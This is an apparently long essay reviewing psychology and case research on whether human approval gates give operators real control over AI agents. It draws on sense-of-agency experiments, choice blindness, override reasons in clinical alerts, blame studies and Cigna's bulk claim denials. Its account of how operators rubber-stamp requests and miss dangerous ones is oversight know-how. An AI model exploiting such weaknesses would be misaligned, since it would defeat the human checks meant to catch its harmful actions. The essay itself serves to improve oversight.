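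The trials without a keypress are essential because people misjudge short intervals anyway. In one of the experiments below, participants reproduced a 600-millisecond gap as 740 milliseconds on average, and a 1,000-millisecond gap as 820 milliseconds. Someone who holds the bar for 820 milliseconds after a one-second gap may be estimating every gap as closer to the middle of the range than it was.

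An older method uses a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. Participants report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. If the press caused the tone, the press tends to seem later than it was and the tone earlier. The clock method shows which of the two events shifted, while a single estimate of the interval between them shows only the total shift.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes weaknesses in both measures. People who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they felt the same in all of them. Binding is less open to this bias but very noisy, so researchers have to average over many trials and can't use it to find out how an operator felt about one particular approval.

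### Does binding measure agency or causation?

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras described the effect in 2002 and found that it disappeared when the movement was involuntary. Many researchers therefore call it intentional binding and treat it as a sign of agency that doesn't depend on self-report.

Critics think temporal binding reflects something simpler. Hoerl, in *Temporal Binding and the Perception/Cognition Boundary*, describes it as an effect that occurs when people observe two events they believe are causally connected. On this view, the interval can seem shorter even when the person has done nothing.

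*No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* tested the role of intention by having a voluntary movement, a passive movement or an outside event trigger a sound or a flash. All three were about equally predictable. Estimates of the interval between trigger and outcome were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but both were shorter than after the outside event, an effect called binding. The paper concludes that binding comes from combining sensations and predicting their timing, and that researchers should reconsider using it as a stand-in for agency.

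The dispute isn't settled. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, note that other researchers have found contrary results for involuntary movements. They also cite the defence that binding can still indicate agency for voluntary actions if the causal link is equally strong in all the conditions compared.

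This matters for approval gates because an operator who clicks "approve" causes the action whether or not they have read the request. If binding follows causation, approving by reflex could produce as much binding as approving after careful thought. Binding is also of little use for studying refusals, because a refused action has no effect whose timing the operator could judge, unless the system marks the refusal with its own signal. Ratings, though biased, are more direct evidence of how operators feel.

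### Berberian's flight simulator

The experiment closest to an approval gate is also one of the smallest. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, recruited 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Participants watched their aircraft follow a planned route on a screen. When another aircraft blocked the way, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The simulator always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied who did the rest:

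| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | System | Participant | Participant |
| Operator engagement only | System | System | Participant |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

A message reporting whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the engagement. Participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. Each did nine trials at each level and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

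At each step towards full automation, participants rated their own causal role lower and judged the delay to be longer, which indicates less binding. All of these differences were statistically reliable, but the effect on binding depended on the longer delays and was not reliable at 0.75 seconds.

The third level resembles an approval gate, because the system has prepared everything and nothing happens until the person presses the button. At this level, participants felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than when they themselves entered a heading the system had chosen, but more responsible than when they only watched. Pressing the button therefore seems to have preserved some of the feeling of responsibility, though less than at either level where participants had more to do.

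There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Participants gave one rating per level after a block of identical trials, so they could easily see what was changing and rate accordingly. The last step, from pressing a button to watching, also removed the only physical movement, and movement alone may affect how people perceive time. Berberian and colleagues report an average within-person correlation of −0.84 between the two measures, but each correlation rests on only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation would correlate about as strongly.

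Participants at the third level also had little to decide. Their task didn't include judging whether the proposed heading was good, whereas the purpose of an approval gate is to have a person judge proposals.

### Pressing a key when the computer prompts it

In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) ran a larger and simpler online experiment with 180 people recruited through a university's student mailing list. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed. A second group did the same after an alert from the computer. For the third group, the computer triggered the tone. Everyone then reproduced the interval of 1.25 to 2.25 seconds that had preceded the tone.

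On average, people who acted freely reproduced the interval 29 milliseconds too short, those who acted on an alert 31 milliseconds too long, and those who only listened 84 milliseconds too long. An alert before the keypress removed roughly half of the difference between acting freely and only listening. These differences are small compared with the intervals, which lasted more than a second, and individual estimates varied by several hundred milliseconds.

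The researchers also varied mental load by having participants remember either two or eight letters on each trial. The number of letters made no reliable difference for those who acted freely or only listened, but in the group that answered prompts, the average error rose from 2 milliseconds with two letters to 61 with eight.

If this carries over to approval gates, operators who answer requests while concentrating on other work, as most programmers who use coding agents do, would feel less involved in the actions they approve. But the result is tentative. The experiment didn't reproduce the earlier finding that mental load weakens binding when people act freely, and its alert only told people that they could now press a key, without giving them a proposal to accept or reject.

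Zanatto and colleagues recommend that a system give information or instructions about two seconds before it needs the operator to act. Their data can't support this, because they varied the delay between the keypress and the tone, not the delay between the alert and the keypress.

### Pressing the key that the system has chosen

Two French experiments come closer to the content of an approval request, because their systems assess which action to take. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues had participants steer away from obstacles. Participants chose the direction on some trials, and the system imposed it on others. The system sometimes displayed its confidence in the direction to take.

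The study found that both the imposed choice and the display of confidence were associated with a stronger sense of agency, more confidence in the decision and better performance. The researchers suggest that automation helped by making the decision less demanding. The effects were modest, and the team expected a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations when planning a follow-up.

That follow-up, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), analysed data from 34 people who each completed 432 trials. Participants saw a cloud of dots drifting left or right among other dots moving at random, and pressed an arrow key to avoid the cloud. They chose the key themselves on half the trials, and on the other half had to press the key the system had chosen, which was marked by a red square. A sound followed the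 key press, and they judged whether the gap between the two had lasted 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds.

Making people press a key they hadn't picked didn't weaken binding. Participants underestimated the gap by 137 milliseconds when they chose freely and by 151 when they carried out the system's choice, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system didn't show its confidence, the figures were 121 and 156, so binding was reliably stronger when the choice was imposed. When it did show its confidence, the two kinds of trial didn't differ reliably.

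The follow-up also varied how often the system was right, and the results make it harder to say what binding measures. Binding was strongest with the least reliable system (159 milliseconds, against 127 with the most reliable one), so a company that chose a product by binding alone would choose the one that made the most mistakes. Yet people preferred the reliable system, rating its usefulness at 67 on average and the unreliable one's at 45.

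Vantrepotte and colleagues explain that people put more effort into the task when the system is unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort. But the 2022 study attributed a stronger sense of agency to a lighter mental load, and Zanatto's prompted participants showed more binding when they had less to remember. These results could be reconciled, for instance by distinguishing effort spent on the task from effort spent on something else, but no experiment has tested this. In the follow-up, the researchers didn't ask participants how much control they felt, for fear that answering would influence their later ratings of the system. So we don't know whether participants would have said they felt in control while pressing the key they were told to press.

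*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews experiments in which participants had less sense of agency when another person ordered them to act than when they acted freely. The people giving the orders also had less sense of agency than when they acted themselves. An operator who approves an AI agent's request is in some ways like the person giving orders, because the agent carries out the action.

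### A partner who might act

An AI agent may also affect how people feel just by being able to act. Le, Burke and Bayliss tested this by asking participants to press the space bar to stop an expanding circle before it turned red. Participants lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if nobody stopped the circle in time. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a supposed artificial partner with a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a short program that acted on 30% of trials.

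The table compares trials on which participants stopped the circle themselves, so Bobby had changed nothing:

| | Alone | With Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (123 people), control rating out of 100 | 69 | 63 |
| Second experiment (102 people), control rating out of 100 | 72 | 62 |
| First experiment, reproduced interval as a share of the real one | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Second experiment, reproduced interval as a share of the real one | 0.89 | 0.84 |

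In the first experiment, people who only watched the circle stop by itself rated their control at 32 and reproduced the interval as 1.10 times its real length. Working with Bobby therefore lowered the ratings towards those of a spectator but increased binding, moving it further from a spectator's. The drop in ratings is better supported, because the evidence for the extra binding was weak in the first experiment and only just reached the usual threshold when the researchers combined both experiments.

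In the second experiment, participants also worked while Bobby only observed. Their ratings stayed at 70, close to the 72 they gave when alone, so the lower ratings when Bobby could act seem to be due to that ability rather than to Bobby's presence. Le and colleagues suggest the same for binding, but the evidence is weaker because binding with Bobby observing didn't differ reliably from binding in either of the other conditions.

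They propose that ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. Binding may also be stronger when people act by choice, since they could have left the circle to Bobby. One measure can rise while the other falls, so anyone claiming that a design "restores the sense of agency" needs to name the measure.

Bobby is more like an agent running under automatic approval or a veto window than one that waits for human approval. An operator who knows that the agent may act at any moment might feel less in control even of their own actions.

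### Does pressing "approve" restore the feeling?

The answer depends on what people do apart from pressing. In the table, a lower number of milliseconds means more binding.

| Study | Person chooses and acts | Person only presses | Person only watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues, both measures | Strongest agency | Weaker | Weakest |
| Zanatto and colleagues, error in the interval | −29 ms | +31 ms, after an alert | +84 ms |
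| Vantrepotte and colleagues, error in the interval | −137 ms | −151 ms, on the system's choice | Not tested |
| Le and colleagues, first experiment, rating | 69 | Not tested | 32 |

Pressing a button seems to give people more sense of agency than watching does. It is uncertain whether it gives them less than choosing does. The flight simulator and prompted-keypress experiments suggest that it does, but the dot experiment suggests otherwise. Only the flight simulator experiment, which had 13 participants, provides ratings from people who merely confirmed an action.

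No study isolates an approval step. In all three experiments with a press-only condition, people pressed because the task required it. At a real gate they can also refuse, which may be what makes approval feel like a decision. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt more agency the more alternatives they had, and least when only one was available. A gate that lets operators refuse gives them two alternatives, to approve or to reject. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents present several options, which might therefore strengthen operators' sense of agency as well as give them something to compare.

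A proper test would show three groups the same proposals. In the first group, each action would go ahead only if the person pressed a button. In the second, pressing the button would only acknowledge a message, and the action would go ahead regardless. The third group would have no button. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the power to refuse adds to the sense of control, and comparing the last two would show how much pressing a button adds. If some proposals were harmful, the experiment could also measure whether people who feel more in control catch more errors. It would need to run for dozens of proposals, because the sense of control could fade along with attention.

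### Small and empty control

People can be satisfied with very little control. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described the "illusion of control", using a lottery among office workers. Some chose their $1 ticket and others were given one. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although choosing a ticket did not change its odds of winning.

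A high price could also reflect attachment to a ticket or fear of regretting the sale. Langer tested the effect of choosing a ticket, but not of approving one that a machine has picked. People who approve a ticket could resemble either those who chose their own or those who were given one.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants forecast students' test scores, with a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% when they could adjust each forecast by up to two percentile points. Allowing adjustments of ten points raised this only to 71%, which suggests that people wanted some control but cared little how much.

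In this case a nearly symbolic concession helped, because the model was better than most people and those who used it forecast more accurately. At an approval gate, the same concession could make people comfortable with a system they ought to stop.

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants a social media feed with controls over what it showed. (This is a different team from the one behind the meta-analysis of human–AI combinations.) People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether these worked or behaved at random. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves. An operator with an ineffective gate might similarly conclude that they should have read a request more carefully, even though it didn't contain the information they needed.

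Users can't easily tell whether a setting has changed their feed, which probably contributed to the illusion of control. An operator who blocks an agent from deleting a file can check whether the file is still there, but operators who approve nearly everything rarely test a gate this way.

People can even feel that they caused something that never happened. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which people typed random letters for five minutes without seeing the screen. They then rated how responsible they felt for words the experimenters claimed to have found in the text. Nobody had typed these words, but people rated themselves more responsible for "deer", which they had seen in an earlier task, than for the others. For the same reason, a request that matches what an operator was already thinking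 might feel like the operator's own idea.

Better results can also increase people's sense of control while their real control shrinks. In one of the studies that Pagliari and colleagues review, people moved a dot to a target while a computer ignored their wrong commands. They felt more in control than when the computer obeyed every command, at least when a delay in the dot's response made the task hard. In a similar experiment, the feeling persisted even when researchers told people the computer was responsible for their improvement.

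Vantrepotte and colleagues describe research by Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), who found that assistance increased the sense of agency up to a point but reduced it once automation exceeded about 90%, although performance kept improving. A small contribution may be enough to preserve people's sense of agency, but they seem to notice when their contribution becomes negligible.

### The case for felt control

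A sense of control may still be worth having for its own sake. Operators who have stopped following a system are slow to notice its failures and bad at taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Pagliari and colleagues argue that losing the sense of agency may contribute to this problem. They accept that deliberately creating an illusion of control is ethically doubtful, but think designers should weigh that against benefits such as keeping operators engaged.

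The most convincing part of their argument concerns attention. They cite evidence that people monitor events they control more closely than other events, and that brain signals linked to checking the results of an action weaken when people feel less agency. If pressing "approve" makes an action feel like the operator's own, the operator might watch its results and notice sooner if something is wrong. Pressing the button would then be useful even if the operator had barely read the request. No one appears to have tested this at an approval gate.

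The evidence on readiness to intervene comes mostly from driving and is harder to interpret. Pagliari and colleagues mention a study in which drivers were slower to brake in an emergency when using cruise control. But those drivers had actually given up control of their speed, and their feet may have been further from the brake, so the delay may have had nothing to do with their sense of control.

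Victor and colleagues (2018) studied drivers supervising a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 still hit an obstacle they were looking at. Wen and colleagues conclude from this study that the key part of a driver's engagement is mental. That counts against requiring an approval click to keep operators alert, since someone who has stopped thinking about the task can still easily click, just as a driver can still hold the wheel.

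Acceptance is the other main benefit, because a safety system protects nobody if people switch it off, as many users of coding agents do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested whether telling operators what a system is about to do helps. According to Pagliari and colleagues, such messages improved both the sense of control and acceptance of the system. Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) similarly report in a conference poster, *Sense of Agency in Human–AI Interaction*, that the sense of agency in simulated autonomous driving was highest when the system explained both its immediate and its longer-term intentions.

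In an earlier experiment in Berberian and Le Blaye's review, displaying a robot's intentions did not make people feel more in control. Participants shared control of the robot in a video game, with between 30% and 70% of the authority over it. They felt more in control when they had more authority and when the robot did better. The effect of displaying intentions may depend on whether people can use the information, which would be easier while supervising an aircraft than while steering a robot around obstacles.

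Acceptance and the sense of agency also don't always go together. In Vantrepotte's dot experiment, people preferred the reliable system but showed more binding with the unreliable one. Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations make people feel more agency, which in turn makes them accept the system. Vantrepotte's result fits poorly with this proposal, unless binding is the wrong measure of what they mean by agency.

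Explaining what an action will do is still a better way to increase operators' sense of control than adding a button that does nothing. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, operators had higher catch rates when requests included that information, so if it also makes them feel more in control, the feeling would have some basis. A stop button that does nothing could be dangerous, because an operator who trusts it will press it in an emergency and wait.

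## How people justify approvals and overrides afterwards

Operators can be wrong about how much control they had and why they used it as they did. Organisations often keep an operator's stated reason as proof that somebody thought about the decision, so it matters whether these reasons are true.

### Choice blindness

In the best-known experiment on mistaken reasons, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) showed each participant 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had turned down.

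The 120 participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every later sign of suspicion is counted. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some praised features that only the face in their hand had, while others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked. Having five seconds to choose instead of two did not reliably change how many swaps people noticed, but people with unlimited time noticed more.

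Later experiments repeated the effect, but its size varied widely. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched jams and teas that people had just chosen, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of switches at once but more than half in retrospect. Participants in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* noticed 19% of switches at once and 61% in the end.

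The difference between the immediate and final figures suggests that some people notice the swap but don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with photographs on a computer, without a card trick that might convince people the picture must be theirs. The 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the deception and showed them all the pairs, the participants picked out 84% of the swapped ones. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they hadn't reported. Ten participants never objected, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they hadn't chosen. Most of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

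Johansson had already rejected this explanation for the original study, telling the British Psychological Society's BPS Digest that interviews showed participants weren't just afraid to speak up. The two accounts could both be right, since a good card trick gives people less reason to doubt themselves than a computer does. The distinction makes little difference to anyone reading an approval log, because someone who sincerely invents a reason can leave the same entry as someone who knowingly goes along with a mistake.

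*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) seems to be the closest test with AI output. Fifty people recruited online chose the better of two AI answers, the kind of judgment companies use to train language models. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the person's choice and asked for a justification. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps. One participant rejected an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate. But participants agreed with the existing labels for these answers only 56% of the time, so many of their preferences were probably weak.

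Wu's participants received no advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would defend a recommendation they had rejected. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a researcher could show operators a request they had refused, marked as approved, and ask why they approved it.

People may also not notice how much advice has influenced them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's answers to moral questions changed participants' judgments when they came with reasons, but had little effect without them. Participants who saw the reasons were also more satisfied with their own answers. The paper cites a 2023 study in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its influence. An operator could similarly approve a request because the agent explained it persuasively, and sincerely describe the decision as entirely their own.

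These experiments show that people can give a fluent, confident reason that played no part in their decision, so finding out whether a reason is true requires checking it against other evidence. They don't show that ordinary explanations are usually false. The experimenters created the mismatches, mostly in choices that had no consequences, and asking people why they chose the face in the photo they are holding invites them to describe that face.

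### Checking doctors' reasons against patient records

Hospitals have such evidence because a doctor who overrides a drug alert often has to select a reason, and the patient's record shows what the doctor did next. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared the reasons with the records for alerts about drug combinations likely to cause serious injury. They studied 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals.

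The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, 496 in all. They judged 338 of these appropriate and searched those patients' records for evidence supporting the clinician's reason.

| Reason the clinician selected | Overrides checked | Confirmed by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
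| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) had a possible reason in the notes |

Clinicians who promised to monitor a patient usually hadn't ordered the test in time, while those who gave no explanation usually had a plausible reason for overriding. A manager who read only the override log would misjudge which group had better grounds. The 81% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers checked only whether enough time had passed for the newer drug to build up in the body, which doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it.

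Because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode most often, clinicians outside it may have kept more of their promises. A broken promise isn't necessarily a lie, since a busy doctor can mean to order a test and forget. Experience didn't seem to make clinicians more likely to follow through. The published percentages imply that staff physicians did what they had said in about 47% of cases and the other clinicians in the sample in about 75%, although this comparison doesn't adjust for differences in their patients or prescriptions.

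Override menus add to the problem by listing promises as reasons. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert, 89% of overrides came with a promise to do something later, such as repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) recommends alerts that let doctors take the promised action immediately. That may help, but the clinicians in Slight's study could already order follow-up tests when they overrode the alert, and most of those who promised monitoring still didn't order it.

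Letting people type their own reasons has other drawbacks. In the study by Slight and colleagues, clinicians chose "other" for 98 of the 496 overrides but typed an explanation for only 18 of those. Even when doctors enter a reason, the pharmacists who review their orders often find it ambiguous, according to *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015).

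Collecting no reasons would make auditing harder, though. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, which studied a system that didn't ask for reasons, had to add a category for cases that might be impossible to judge. With even an unreliable reason, an auditor knows what to look for in the patient's record.

### Does asking for a reason change the decision?

Asking people for a written reason can change what they decide, but much depends on who will read it. In a trial of alerts about warfarin and painkillers, making clinicians respond before they could continue didn't reduce prescribing. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) did find a reduction in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Doctors who prescribed antibiotics for certain respiratory infections were prompted to type a justification, which went into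 the patient's record for colleagues to see. If they left the box empty, the record stated that they had given no justification.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% of visits in practices where this prompt asked doctors to write a reason, and from 24% to 13% in the control practices. The researchers estimated that the prompt caused about seven percentage points of the fall. The effect faded after the prompts stopped. A year later, the rate had risen from about 6% to 10%, while it had continued to fall in the control group.

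A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges who departed from the default had to record a reason, but a few words were enough. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases increased only slightly and judges drifted back towards their old habits. The law introduced several changes together, so these results don't isolate the effect of requiring a reason. No study seems to have checked judges' recorded reasons against case files the way Slight and colleagues checked clinicians' reasons.

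Research on accountability helps explain when requiring people to justify their decisions works. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want to know how people decided rather than just how things turned out. People also shouldn't know the audience's opinion, because they tend to adopt it.

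People tend to defend a decision if they learn only after making it that they must explain it. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read the evidence in a criminal case. They gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first if they didn't expect to justify their verdict, or if they learned of this requirement only after reading the evidence. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias.

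Explaining a choice may also make people more attached to it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found that when people were shown a face they had rejected and accepted it as their own choice, they later rated it as more attractive. An operator who justifies a careless approval could become more willing to approve similar requests.

Studies suggest that holding people accountable reduces over-reliance on automation in some groups but not others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of over-reliance. A 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no such effect from telling pilots they would have to account for their performance, but pilots who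 already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Professionals may already hold themselves to a standard that an outside demand doesn't change.

For an approval gate, this suggests telling operators in advance that someone will ask them to explain a random sample of their decisions, including approvals. If only overrides need a reason, operators can avoid giving one by agreeing with the machine. The person asking should also know enough to recognise a stock answer, and shouldn't reveal which decision they would have preferred. No one has tested whether this would help operators catch more of an AI agent's harmful actions.

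### Who gets the blame

Operators may also have to defend an approval after something goes wrong. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imagined crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Either a person drove and the car could take over, or the car drove and the person could take over.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup driver took over and caused a crash. Participants put more blame on the driver that made the mistake, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup didn't intervene, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the machine less than the person.

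The stories with two errors resemble cases where an operator lets a harmful action through. But the backup drivers in Awad's stories failed to act, while an operator at an approval gate clicks "yes". Observers might blame the operator more for clicking, or less if the prompt didn't make the danger clear.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can become a pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. Public accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had been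 working from misleading instruments.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. The software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had effective control, because braking in time would probably have prevented the death, but Uber had decided to rely on one person to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened.

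Operators also need to know whether following advice or overriding it is safer for them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or unusual treatment. Accepting advice to give standard treatment reduced the doctor's perceived liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual treatment and giving standard treatment instead offered no similar protection.

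Bernstein and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged than when there had been no AI. When the AI had missed it too, verdicts didn't differ reliably from those without an AI, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection.

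Operators may approve something they think is wrong if a mistaken override would bring them more blame than a mistaken approval. Suppose operators who want to override are right 60% of the time, and a mistaken override brings two units of blame while a mistaken approval brings one. Approving then brings 0.6 units of blame on average and overriding brings 0.8, so approving is safer for the operator even though overriding would more often be correct. An employer could reduce this pressure by judging operators on what they knew and checked at the time, which is also the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found most helpful.

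### Cigna's bulk sign-offs

An approval can serve as a record of review even when hardly any review took place. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were denying claims in bulk. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked whether Cigna covered the treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed off the denial.

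According to ProPublica, company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months. Even someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each.

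Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, which the software approves automatically when the codes are right. It later added that PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI. Although patients could still be left with a bill, Cigna also said PxDx didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

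The speed doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. If a claim depends on whether two codes match, a computer can decide it correctly and a doctor has little to add. But an accurate record would then show that a rule decided the claim, because a doctor's signature implies a medical judgment, which no doctor can make in 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They allege that it used an algorithm, PxDx, to reject hundreds of thousands of insurance claims without the individual review that California law requires (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). On 30 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the suit proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also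 agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet.

The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) named six plaintiffs. Only two remained after another left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let the case proceed on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on that request or on whether the doctors' sign-offs met the legal requirements for review.

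### Green's argument and the value of a named person

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and makes a broader case against relying on human sign-off. Many of the policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they can't. The policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and its supplier can shift the blame to the person who made that decision.

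Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The argument that people are poor at oversight is strong for streams of routine requests, where Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. It is weaker for small numbers of well-explained requests, since Hossain's volunteers caught about three-quarters of the unsafe ones under the best design. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is plausible but harder to test, because we would need to know which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human check. Green's remedy also depends on another approval step, and the officials responsible could approve an agency's evidence with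 little scrutiny, just as some British financial firms' boards approved every change for a year.

One reply is that a person can do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, including explaining decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and taking responsibility. Someone refused a benefit can ask a named official to explain the decision and reconsider it, and a regulator can question that official under oath. These roles have value even if the official corrects only one decision in 500, so correcting few errors isn't enough reason to remove the official.

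An official can answer for a decision only if they know enough to explain it and have the authority to change it. A doctor who has spent 1.2 seconds on a claim can't explain its denial any better than the software could, so putting the doctor's name on the denial only gives the patient someone to blame.

The named person can be a manager instead of the operator. British banking rules require firms to make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business. An organisation that uses approval gates could likewise name the manager who decides how many requests each operator receives and what information comes with them. If operators are approving requests without reading them, that manager can hire another reviewer or reduce the number of requests.
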